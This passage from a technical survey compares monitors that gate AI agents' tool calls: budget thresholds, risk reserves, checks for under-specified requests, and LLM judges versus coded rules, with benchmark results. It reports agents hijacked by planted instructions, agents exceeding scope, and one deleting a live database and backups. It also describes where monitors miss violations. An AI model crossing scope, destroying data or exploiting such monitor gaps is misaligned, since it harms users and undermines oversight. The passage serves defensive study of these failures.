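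RATION gets such a signal from records of earlier runs. It groups similar tasks and, for each group, finds the 95th percentile of three quantities: the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone, and the number of tokens. When a call would take a new run past one of these thresholds, the monitor holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then multiplies the threshold by 1.5, so a threshold of 20 calls would become 30 and then 45. After five interventions the threshold would be 7.6 times its original value, so it repeatedly prompts the agent to reconsider but does not cap usage. Limits from the user's request never rise, and the monitor blocks any call that would exceed them.

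Du and colleagues tested RATION on four public benchmarks that attack agents with planted instructions, so the results measure protection from attacks rather than savings. On DTap, the most difficult of the four, RATION cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack hardly changed, from 80.7% to 80.4%. On the other three benchmarks, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The table shows what each type of control contributed on one of them, AgentDyn.

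| Controls in use | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Rules on single calls, from the request | 22.4% | 65.0% |
| Also limits on totals, from the request | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| Also a list of tools used in similar tasks | 5.9% | 70.0% |
| Also the thresholds from earlier runs | 1.4% | 63.3% |

Limits on totals more than halved the number of attacks that got past the rules on single calls. The thresholds from earlier runs stopped most of the remaining attacks, but task completion during attacks fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. The figures for tasks without an attack are uncertain by about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so the differences between them mean little. RATION updates its totals only after a call executes, so if an agent made several calls at once, the monitor would need reservations to avoid the race described above.

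TokenOps looks for waste with fixed rules. When a run has used about 80% of its budget, the system switches to a cheaper model or shortens the prompt. If the same action keeps producing the same result, it first inserts a correction into the agent's instructions and then stops the run. Microsoft reports that in 27 of its own trials, the average cost fell from 6.8 to 1.4 cents and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The baseline had no cost control, and a run that finished its task over the cap counted as a failure, so the rise is partly a result of the test's design.

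The trials also don't show whether the cheaper runs gave equally good answers. Microsoft says it would need a judge model to decide whether money was well spent, and it has not yet built one. Such a judge could safely recommend stopping early as long as it couldn't override the cap. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that if an action must pass both a hard check and a judge, even an inaccurate judge can't let through anything the hard check would have stopped.

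### Charging actions to a reserve

A spending limit doesn't cover actions such as deleting a database table, which may cost nothing to run but a great deal to undo. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a budget for risk, modeled on the reserves that insurers hold. The monitor compares each action with a safe default. For a large refund, the default is a draft for a person to approve, and for a deletion, it is a log entry describing the proposed deletion. The monitor then assigns the action a toll, which is a cautious estimate of how much more the action could cost than its default.

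The action goes ahead only if its toll is no more than the remaining reserve. With a reserve of 100 and tolls of 40, an agent could take two such actions, but for a third the monitor would use the safe default or involve a person. Much as with a payment, the monitor quotes the toll, sets aside that much of the reserve and then commits the action.

Chen tried this on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded airline and retail tasks from a public benchmark. The reserve needed to release half of the authority the agents sought, by Chen's measure, ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, so an operator would have to set the reserve separately for each type of work. In live tests with three models and a real database, the monitor prevented all losses when the reserve was small. But a small reserve blocks most risky actions, so this result is weak evidence that the tolls are accurate.

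The reserve also doesn't replace a spending cap. Chen's scheme treats refunds and credits below a fixed amount as approved in advance, with a toll of zero. If that amount were 50 dollars, an agent could issue any number of 45-dollar refunds without using up the reserve. Chen keeps the amount fixed so that a large remaining reserve can't make large refunds count as small ones. Limiting the sum of many small refunds would still require a running total.

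## How can a monitor tell that the user's intent is under-specified?

An under-specified request leaves out a fact that isn't stored anywhere, so a monitor can't look it up as it can the two numbers needed for a budget check. The agent usually guesses the missing fact before the monitor receives the call, so a request to "pay the usual supplier" reaches the monitor as an apparently complete payment to Harlow Paper.

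How much code can do about this depends on what the request leaves open.

| What is missing | Example | What code can test | What takes a reading of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument | "Pay Harlow Paper", with no amount | Whether a required field is empty, or holds a value found in neither the request nor a trusted record | Whether the user meant the invoice that the agent found |
| A single target | "Pay the usual supplier", when two fit | Whether a search returns more than one match | Which search "the usual supplier" stands for |
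| The scope | "Clear out the old invoices" | Whether the call has a wildcard, a permanent flag or no end date | Whether the user wanted everything that matches |
| The permission | "Fix the test database", when the agent can also reach the live one | Whether the agent's credentials allow the action, or a list marks it as needing approval | Whether this request authorizes this action |

An empty field is the easiest gap to detect, but an agent may fill the field with a made-up amount. A better check tests where the value came from, as *Soteria* does for refund amounts. For the Harlow payment, code could require the amount to match an unpaid invoice from Harlow. If Harlow has sent two unpaid invoices, both fit the request, and the monitor still needs to find out which one the manager meant.

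The monitor can count matching targets only after someone has decided what to search for. If a programmer takes the "usual" supplier to mean one that the company pays every month, the search finds two, and the monitor asks the user which one they meant. A programmer who took it to mean the supplier paid most recently would get exactly one match, so the monitor would not ask.

A call's scope is often visible in the call, so Hossain and colleagues could write a rule that flags wildcards. But a wildcard is correct when the user wants every temporary file gone, and an agent can delete just as much without one by listing 4,000 files individually.

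Credentials are a poor guide to permission because they often allow far more than the current request needs. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The instruction did not confine the agent to that copy, and it deleted the company's live database and backups. The deletion worked, so a check on the agent's credentials would have passed.

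### Two checks for the R-Judge failures

Two conditions would catch the permanent smart-lock access in R-Judge, which the user wanted only from 2 to 3 p.m.:

```
if call.tool == "grant_access":
    if call.permanent or call.end is None:
        ask("This access never ends. Continue?")
    elif call.start < wanted.start or call.end > wanted.end:
        ask("This goes beyond the requested time. Continue?")
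```

To check the first condition, a monitor needs only the call and the knowledge that a missing end time means permanent access. The condition resembles the rule that Hossain and colleagues added to their monitor. That rule raised the monitor's F1 on R-Judge's smart-device records from 0.462 to 0.518, so most of the difficulty with those records remained.

The second condition would also catch week-long access, but it needs `wanted`, the requested window on the right day. Simple code could extract that window from "2 to 3 p.m.", but extracting it from "while I'm at the dentist" would require a language model and probably the user's calendar.

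The user in this record gave the hours and the agent ignored them, so the request was not under-specified. If the user had written only "let the guest in", the first condition would still trigger a question, but the second would have nothing to compare.

For the email that went to the wrong Jason, a check could look like this:

```
if call.tool == "send_email":
    matches = contacts.search(name_in_request)
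    if len(matches) > 1:
        ask("Which of these people?", matches)
```

To tell that "Jason" is ambiguous, the monitor needs the contact list and the name as the user gave it. It should not take the name from the agent's call, because the agent has already replaced "Jason" with one person's address. Matching words in the request against first names in the contact list would work for "Jason" but not for "my brother". It would also trigger an unnecessary question if the user had written "Jason from accounting" and only one Jason worked there.

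Hossain and colleagues suggest a rule that counts the matches returned by the agent's earlier search, so the monitor doesn't need to interpret the request. The rule fails if the agent guesses a surname before it searches, because the search then returns one person.

Neither version helps if the contact list contains only one Jason and the user meant somebody else.

### How often agents guess

A monitor could ignore these gaps if agents reliably asked about them. Ji and colleagues tested whether they do, using 69 kinds of software-operations task, such as deleting an old code branch or rolling back a release. They based each task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behavior.

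Each task has one fully specified instruction, written by hand, and 31 variants made by substituting words in it. The variants differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels) and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared one (two levels). That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per task and 2,208 in total. The system and the correct outcome stay the same across variants, so only the wording can explain a difference between them.

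The agents worked in isolated containers, with requests for confirmation turned off. After each run, code compared the system's state with lists of what should and should not have changed.

| Agent software and model | Wrong target | Beyond scope | Either error | Correct and within scope | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 21.4% | 44.5% |
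| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 19.8% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 15.5% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 25.3% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 36.8% | 1.7% |

These are shares of all runs. The much higher figure in the paper's abstract, 55.8–67.8% with at least one error, is a share of only the runs in which the agent acted.

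Vague targets caused the most trouble. When the instruction named the target exactly, 10% of the agents' actions hit a wrong one, compared with 75% at the vaguest level. A high error rate is almost inevitable at that level, because the instruction fits several objects and the benchmark accepts only one. It is more telling that agents still acted in about 60% of these runs, compared with 71% when the target was exact. They were also hardly more careful on shared systems, acting in 64.0% of runs there and 65.5% on contained ones. These pooled figures are weighted towards DeepSeek-v4, the model that acted most often.

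How often an agent asked depended on both its model and its software. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking, but they did not test that explanation.

Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less certain. As the action became vaguer, Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code at first asked more often, reaching 63% of runs, but then asked in only 50% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an agent with four candidate branches can ask which one the user means, whereas a vague aim offers no obvious question. The same would apply to a monitor. It can ask the manager to choose between two suppliers, but asking "Are you sure?" gives the manager little help.

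None of these models was among the strongest by late 2026, and a better model may guess less. In the benchmark, agents went beyond the scope in 14–38% of runs on most kinds of task, but in 60% on deployment and traffic tasks and 77% on infrastructure tasks. The tasks with the higher rates involve settings that many systems share, so a small edit can have wide effects. An operator could list the tools that change such settings and have code require confirmation for all of them, without interpreting the request.

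The benchmark's scoring code can identify wrong targets because Ji and colleagues specified the correct one. A deployed monitor doesn't have that information and must infer the target from the request.

### Can a judge find the scope in the request?

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) tested how much LLM judges depend on the user's request. It used agents that test the security of web applications, where the same call can be permitted against one machine and illegal against another. The user's request states the limits, so the evaluation measures whether judges can apply a stated scope, not whether they notice a missing one.

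Five professional security testers labeled every one of the 4,897 tool calls in 100 trajectories, and their majority vote classified 7.7% of the calls as violations. Eight judges then rated each call with different amounts of information. The table shows the share of violations that five of the judges caught.

| Judge | General policy only | Also the request | Also earlier calls | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
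| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 78.8% | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 94.2% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 80.8% | 42.8% | 43.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 90.7% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.9% | 86.5% | 76.1% | 63.0% |

In the first column, a language model read the same general safety policy for every task. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that a fixed policy cannot enforce a scope that the user states only in the request. They did not test coded rules, but rules given the same inputs would have the same problem.

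Seeing the agent's earlier calls helped GLM-5.2 but made most of the other judges miss more of the calls they should have flagged. With only the policy and the request, Sonnet flagged 14.7% of all calls and caught 81% of those it should have flagged. When it also saw the earlier calls, it flagged 5.6% and caught 43%, though a larger share of its alarms were correct (58%, up from 42%). Perhaps a call seems more normal after a series of similar ones. Each judge rated each call once, so small differences in the table mean little, but Sonnet's drop from 81% to 43% is too large to dismiss.

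The human labels are not perfect either. All five testers agreed on 88% of calls. A single tester had an average F1 of 0.78 against the majority label of the other four, while the best judge reached 0.66 against the majority label of all five.

### Violations without a matching string

The trajectories came from agents working on a companion benchmark, *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 30 tasks asks the agent to recover a secret code that it can reach only by breaking the stated scope. In one task, the agent tests a helpdesk with an ordinary account and has instructions not to change who owns a ticket. The code is in a ticket that the account cannot open, but the agent can use an internal web address to assign the ticket to itself and then read it.

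An agent can submit the code only by breaking the scope, so a short script can prove the violation. Caldwell and colleagues ran eight models on the tasks, and the script found 227 violations in the 1,440 runs with a stated scope. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed the other 1,213 runs and flagged another 331.

In 46 of the 331, the secret code appeared in a tool's output but the agent never submitted it. A text search for the code would have found these 46. In the other 285, the agent crossed the boundary without obtaining the code, for example by sending a request to a forbidden address that returned an error.

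Code with more rules could have caught the 285. The script searches for only one string, and a rule that blocked the helpdesk's internal address would have stopped that route to the ticket. But someone would have to write such rules for every forbidden machine, account and operation in each task, including any alternative names for them. The judge could work from a description, although it had more help than a monitor normally gets. For each task, it received a guide listing what was forbidden and which words in the scope forbade it.

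In one of two checks, Caldwell and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the five testers' labels on 100 trajectories. The judge caught every violation but also flagged nine of the 26 trajectories that most testers had cleared. The team had access to these trajectories while developing the judge, so the result may be too favorable.

For the second check, one expert labeled 100 runs in which the script had found no violation, without knowing the model or the judge's verdict. The expert found violations in 36 of the 50 runs that the judge had flagged and in none of the 50 that it had cleared. If the same 72% rate held for all 331 flagged runs, about 240 would be real violations, though with a sample of 50, anything from roughly 190 to 270 is plausible. The judge evidently found many violations that the script missed, but the published count of 331 is probably too high.

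### Turning the request into limits

Another approach is to have a model interpret the request once, write down what it permits, and leave the enforcement to code. RATION does this for limits on recipients and the number of messages. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose a more general version, which works as follows:

1. The monitor takes the request from the user's own message and ignores any instructions in documents or tool outputs.
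2. A model or a set of rules turns the request into a short-lived record. The record lists the permitted types of action (such as read, create or delete), the permitted resources, limits on the effect, and a confidence score.
3. The monitor hides tools that the record does not justify.
4. When the agent proposes a call, code compares its arguments and expected effect with the record. If they don't fit, the monitor refuses the call or asks the user to clarify.

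If a user asks the agent to create an entry for yesterday with an amount of 23.50, a call with an amount of 2,350 would fail the monitor's check. Similarly, a request to delete record 123 doesn't authorize deleting record 124, even if the agent's credentials allow it. The record of the user's intent can only narrow what the credentials permit, so a badly written one can't give the agent new powers, but it can still permit more than the user asked for. When confidence is low, the monitor must not let the action run immediately.

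When Zhu and Wang supplied the correct limits themselves, the monitor hid every unjustified high-risk tool and accepted no action outside those limits. They tested it on 74 synthetic cases with an attack or an ambiguous request. Since they also wrote the cases, this mostly tests whether the enforcement code does what they intended.

Zhu and Wang gave three open models 55 requests each and had them work out what each request permitted. The models identified the type of action correctly in 73–85% of cases, but the permitted resources in only 18–58%. For example, a model may recognize that the user wants to delete something without identifying which item.

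When the same models produced the limits for a working system, it accepted 40 unsafe drafts in 198 attack or ambiguous trials, but executed none of them, because it held the actions for review. In 24 of the 40, the agent had raised the amount above what the user requested, and the limits were missing or too weak to stop it. The models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the percentages may be out of date. The checks still depend on the model producing adequate limits first, because code can't check a payment against a missing limit.

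### A restriction that changes the meaning of a later action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from NEXUS, measured what happens when a monitor lacks the user's restriction. In its main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file. The agent then proposes to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file's name gives no sign that it contains individual rows.

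Their monitor records which files and data went into each new file. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it, even if the agent used only part of what it read. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor compares this history with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, when the history is incomplete, "unknown".

The full monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps (86%). Without access to the user's restriction, it caught 30 (37.5%), and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 of 120 permitted actions. It could still recognize sensitive data but could not determine whether the user had forbidden sending it. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 80 cases are variants of only 16 templates.

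The restriction alone was not enough either. The monitor caught 48 of the 80 without the record of which files went into which others, and 16 without any memory of earlier steps.

The monitor received the restriction as part of an explicit policy, so these results show how much code can achieve once someone has supplied a restriction, not how well the monitor would extract one from an ordinary message. Under-specified intent is therefore only partly a structural problem. Code can detect a gap it was written to check for, such as a second person named Jason or a missing end time, but a learned model is often needed to recognize that a phrase leaves something open or that the rest of the conversation has already settled it.

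### The cost of asking too often

A monitor could avoid most wrong guesses by asking about every action, but people would soon stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those actions may well be harmless, but a person who approves nearly everything can easily approve a deletion they didn't intend.

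Given the policy and the request, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94% of the violations in *ScopeJudge* but flagged 19% of all calls. At that rate, an average trajectory of 49 calls would have about nine interruptions, five or six of them false alarms. The tasks tempt agents to exceed their scope, so an even larger share of the alarms would probably be false on ordinary work.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues also tested what people do with such questions. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen and asked each person to judge 12 actions, half of them unsafe.

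| What the screen shows | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

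When people saw more information, they approved fewer unsafe actions, but they took longer to decide and rejected slightly more safe ones. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. At 33 seconds each, nine questions would take about five minutes per task. Half of the actions in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. A manager who sees one bad payment in a thousand would probably catch a smaller share of the bad ones.

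Strict limits can also reduce useful work even when the monitor asks the user nothing. Zhu and Wang rescored their recorded trials with a stricter rule that would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut useful drafts from 36 to 15. None of their 108 ordinary trials finished without review, but this is weak evidence about the burden of clarifying questions, because 67 failed when the agent wrote a malformed call and only four ended in a request for clarification.

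Whether a question is worth asking depends on the chance that the guess is wrong (*p*), the loss if it is (*L*), the share of wrong guesses that the person would catch (*s*) and the cost of the interruption (*q*). Asking pays off on average when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *q*.

Suppose the assistant has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong supplier, the manager would notice three out of four mistakes when asked, and an interruption costs one dollar of the manager's time. For an unrecoverable payment of 80 dollars, asking saves 0.1 × 0.75 × 80 = 6 dollars on average, so the monitor should ask. For a payment of 5 dollars, asking saves less than 40 cents, which is less than the interruption costs. Code can often estimate the loss from the amount and whether the payment is reversible. The chance of a wrong guess is harder to estimate and will often have to come from a learned model.

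The monitor can also save the answer. If the manager replies that "the usual supplier" means Harlow Paper, code can look up the phrase next time without asking. The saved answer should apply only to that manager, and the monitor should ask again if the list of regular suppliers changes.

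## Where do learned judges beat explicit rules, and where do they lose?

An LLM judge that reads the whole record of a run usually catches more violations than rules that read one call at a time. Rules that also have the whole record tend to beat the judge when a violation depends on the order of calls, a date or a sum. Five studies from 2026 address this question, and four of them compared judges with explicit rules on the same tasks. Each team tested its own system.

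### Four monitors on the same 152 runs

In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four monitors on 152 recorded runs of agents using skills. Each skill came with written rules, such as validating an archive before deleting the files that went into it. The team labeled the runs by hand and found that 72 of them broke a rule.

| Monitor | What it reads | Misses, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 | F1 |
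|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec rules | The proposed call | 38 (53%) | 12 (15%) | 57.6% |
| Progent, a list of permitted calls | The proposed call | 32 (44%) | 47 (59%) | 50.3% |
| LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.6) | The whole record | 24 (33%) | 5 (6%) | 76.8% |
| VIGIL | The whole record | 3 (4%) | 8 (10%) | 92.6% |

Both single-call systems had a lower F1 than flagging every run would have given (64.3%).

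In one of the runs, an agent processing video from a car's dashboard camera estimated how the camera had moved, then used the estimate to pick out moving objects. The rules required it to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent validated only the final output. Every call was acceptable on its own, and the violation was a missing step between two of them. A rule that checks only the later call can't detect whether the validation happened, while the judge's input at least included the evidence.

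Progent raises false alarms for a different reason. It blocks any call that isn't on its allowlist, and the skills' rules rarely cover every safe command. All 47 false alarms were harmless calls missing from the list.

Li and colleagues wrote the closest AgentSpec rule they could using only the proposed call, and deliberately added no memory, although AgentSpec conditions can read the trajectory. The 57.6% therefore measures single-call rules in general, not the best result achievable with AgentSpec.

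### Why rules with history beat the judge

VIGIL records every tool call, in order, as an event with an action, named arguments, an output and a status. Its rule for the camera run requires every step that uses an estimate *x* to come after a step that validated the same *x*. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks the events against the rule and identifies the call that broke it.

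Claude Opus 4.6 drafts these rules from the skill's text and also served as the judge, so the judge's loss can't be explained by a weaker model. VIGIL, in which the model writes the rules and code applies them to every event, caught 21 more violations than the model did as the judge. Li and colleagues say the judge missed 24 violations because it had no formal way to track order and prerequisites. That is plausible, but they report only one judge setup, and the judge might have caught more with a different prompt.

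Explicit rules depend on the arguments of events as much as on their order. When the team removed the arguments, VIGIL missed 26 violations, two more than the judge. Without arguments, a rule can establish that some validation happened, but not that it covered the right file.

Two features of the test favor VIGIL. The team kept a run as a violation only if the record showed which events broke the rule, so the 4% miss rate leaves out violations that the record doesn't reveal. In one of VIGIL's misses, for example, the agent ran a script that created an archive and deleted the original file in a single call. The model also drafted the rules using names from the finished run. A gate would have only the names that had appeared so far, so the result is better evidence about detecting violations afterwards than about blocking them in time.

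VIGIL's false alarms came from errors in drafting the rules. One skill restricted bulk calendar changes, but the drafted rule omitted the word "bulk" and flagged an agent that moved a single event. A learned judge that reads the skill's original wording avoids this drafting step.

History gives no advantage when a single call reveals the violation. On 629 AgentDojo cases, VIGIL had an F1 of 94.2%, the judge 94.1%, and AgentSpec 91.9%. On 546 tasks for robot agents, the AgentSpec rules beat the judge. They missed 17 of 248 violations and raised two false alarms, while the judge missed 26 violations and raised 41 false alarms.

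### Dates, sums and the meaning of "yes"

A call-by-call audit gives a better idea of what judges get wrong. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examined 160 tool calls that changed a booking or an order in the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. Handwritten rules had marked 60 of them as violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, then judged the same calls from the full conversation.

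On the clauses that the rules cover, the judge and the rules agreed in 51.6% of calls, about the rate expected by chance. Yu and colleagues compared each of the 77 disagreements with the recorded tool results.

| Explanation of the disagreement | Calls |
|---|---|
| The judge got a checkable fact wrong | 30 |
| The two read the policy differently | 43 |
| The rules missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

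Most of the factual errors are ones that code wouldn't make. In four cases, the judge decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour cancellation window. In seven, it refused a cabin change because the customer might already have flown part of the trip, although every flight was still in the future. It also accepted six bookings with wrong baggage charges.

Neither the judge nor the rules made an error in the 43 differences of interpretation. In 24 of them, the agent had announced several changes and the customer had said "yes" once. The judge counted that as approval of all the changes, while the rules counted it as approval of only one. The rules apply whichever reading their author chose. The choice matters here because an unguarded agent broke the airline policy in 66.3% of its changes under the strict reading and 36.8% under the looser one.

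The judge covered more of the policy than the coded rules did. Given the full document, it flagged another 14 calls under clauses that nobody had coded, such as a ban on changing a flight's origin or destination. The judge in ScopeBench also found violations that a short script had missed.

The team chose the sample to include many violations, so the agreement figure doesn't describe ordinary traffic. They also examined only the disagreements, so they would have missed any call that both the judge and the rules got wrong.

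### What the judge costs, and what "not significant" means

Yu and colleagues' own system compiles a policy into a gate. A language model drafts the rules once, and code then removes or repairs those that can't work. For example, one draft rule required customers to identify themselves before any tool ran, including the tools that identify customers. The gate makes no model calls at runtime. It cut the share of changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. A separate set of handwritten rules did the scoring, so these figures don't simply reflect the gate's own verdicts.

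For comparison, the team rebuilt an LLM verifier that reads the dialogue before every change. It made 347 model calls over 250 airline runs and increased the average running time by 74%, while the gate takes microseconds per decision. The overhead depends on the model and hardware, but this type of verifier always needs at least one model call per change.

Differences in task success are much harder to establish. The gate raised the airline agent's average success from 39.2% to 47.6%, but the gain was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 18 points). The data are consistent with no effect, but they fit a large gain better. With only 50 tasks, a non-significant difference between a gate and a verifier would be just as inconclusive, and either could be several points better.

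To show that two monitors perform equally well, a team has to decide in advance the largest difference it would ignore, say three points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. Yu and colleagues found that their compiled rules were not significantly worse than handwritten ones, but they state that their sample is too small to establish equivalence.

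### What a verifier gains from the dialogue

The verifier in *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which Yu and colleagues rebuilt, reads the policy, a checklist for each tool and the whole conversation, then either passes a change or reports what is missing to the agent. Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard, which compiles a policy into Python checks. Those checks can read a call's arguments and look up records, but they receive none of the conversation. By Kang and colleagues' count, 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

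The test used the 50 airline tasks, with three agents and four attempts at each task. The benchmark's own code scored the results. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts.

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The verifier always ran on the same model as the agent, so the gains don't come from a stronger model correcting a weaker one. ToolGuard hurt the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, this agent reliably completed 13 without a guard, five with ToolGuard, and 15 with PolicyGuard.

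In the other 24 tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request, so Kang and colleagues counted every attempted change there as a violation. Across the three agents, ToolGuard missed 15 of 34 violations and PolicyGuard missed two of 37. ToolGuard also blocked 71–79% of all attempted changes, compared with 37–58% for PolicyGuard. A block can be correct even when the customer's request is legitimate, for example if the agent tries to book before the customer has confirmed, so these percentages are not false-block rates. The two guards also judged different calls, because each block changes what the agent does next.

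An experiment with GPT-5.4 isolated the effect of the conversation by giving a simpler version of the verifier the same policy with and without it. Of the 104 runs that required a change, 26% succeeded with the conversation and none succeeded without it, because the verifier then had no way to find the customer's confirmation. The verifier refused forbidden requests slightly more reliably without the conversation, but this is easy for a monitor that blocks almost everything.

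This is strong evidence that a monitor needs the dialogue, but weaker evidence that it has to be a language model. Yu and colleagues' gate also takes facts from the customer's messages. It stores a confirmation as a fact that permits only one change, and this rule accounted for 61% of the gate's blocks on airline tasks. A language model adds an understanding of different wordings. Kang and colleagues argue that coded checks on dialogue rely on keyword lists and fail when a customer rephrases something.

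Their verifier helped much less on the retail and telecom tasks, where GPT-5.4 reliably completed only one more task out of 114 in each domain. When customers falsely said that a supervisor had approved the request, the number of airline tasks that the agent with the verifier refused in all four attempts fell from 24 to 21. Without the verifier, it was 18.

### When blocking raises task success

Hong and colleagues' checks raised task success for two of their agents. *Reason Less, Verify More* explains how this can happen, using four handwritten gates on the airline tasks and no judge. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, so an agent can cancel a ticket against policy. The task then fails because the database is wrong, but no error appears. In the paper's tests, 78% of failures were silent in this way. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent still has a chance to do the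 right thing.

The gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% across 250 runs, and a repetition with 750 new runs gave almost the same result. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate intervened, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change could be due to chance.

Nearly all the benefit came from one gate. When the team compared each block with the benchmark's correct sequence of actions, the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its blocks, but the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. A faulty explicit rule repeats its mistake every time it applies. The cancellation result is also somewhat inflated, because the team wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same set of tasks.

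In one task, the customer gives a false booking time. Agents handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them. The gate reads the booking time from the database, so the customer's claim doesn't affect it.

Blocking helps only if the tools would otherwise carry out the forbidden call. The retail tools already reject many such calls, and the gates made no significant difference there. Successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, mostly because of a bug in one gate. Blocking also doesn't help if the agent can't recover from it. In one airline task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts.

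### Rules that did no better than chance

Explicit rules can also be useless because they test the wrong thing. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, built a monitor that withholds an agent's answer after a second tool error or when the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. Both conditions are only signs that an answer might be wrong. Withholding any answers reduces the number of wrong ones that reach the user, so a fair test compares the monitor with withholding the same number of answers at random.

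Gurram ran the monitor on three open models, with 300 tasks each. If the monitor worked, the answers it withheld would be wrong more often than the model's answers in general.

| Model | Answers withheld | Wrong among tasks withheld | Wrong among all tasks, no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27% | 30% | 45% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13% | 40% | 43% |

The monitor was no better than random on any of them. However, the labels came from a crude text match that agreed with human annotators no better than chance, so this is weak evidence on its own. Gurram got a similar result from a better check on GPT-4o-mini, rescoring those runs with a program that recomputes what the tools should have returned. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the unmonitored agent had got 100 of these wrong. Choosing 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong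 answers. Some of that gap may be variation between runs.

The rule about numbers was probably the main problem. Its pattern also matched list numbers and parts of dates, so it withheld many good answers. By the cruder labels, 85% of the GPT-4o-mini answers withheld after tool errors were wrong, but only 24% of those withheld because of a number were.

Judges clearly failed in one test from the same study. Gurram changed one argument in the agent's first call, for example from London to Manchester, and compared the result with an unchanged run of the same task. Over 1,085 pairs, the program found that the change raised the share of wrong answers by 22.0 percentage points. A panel of three LLM judges put the increase at 2.5 points. The judges could compare the answer only with a description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and not with the temperature that the tool should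 have returned.

Three human annotators given the same descriptions did no better. They disagreed with the program on 18 runs, and the correct tool results supported the program in 16 of them and the annotators in none. Agreement between judges and annotators also varied greatly with the judges' instructions, from slight to substantial (kappa 0.21 to 0.72) across 17 combinations of judge and prompt. The single judge in VIGIL should therefore not be treated as typical.

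### Which conditions favor a learned score?

A learned score should do well when its input contains the evidence, when harm is a matter of degree or meaning, when new cases resemble the calibration data, and when someone can undo the effects of an occasional miss. The five studies support some of these conditions much better than others.

The best-supported condition is that a judge's input must contain the evidence it needs. PolicyGuard's verifier became useless without the dialogue, and Gurram's judges mostly overlooked the wrong arguments because they lacked the correct tool results. But the judge in VIGIL had the whole record and still missed a third of the violations. This condition also doesn't favor learned scores in particular, because rules gained at least as much from history.

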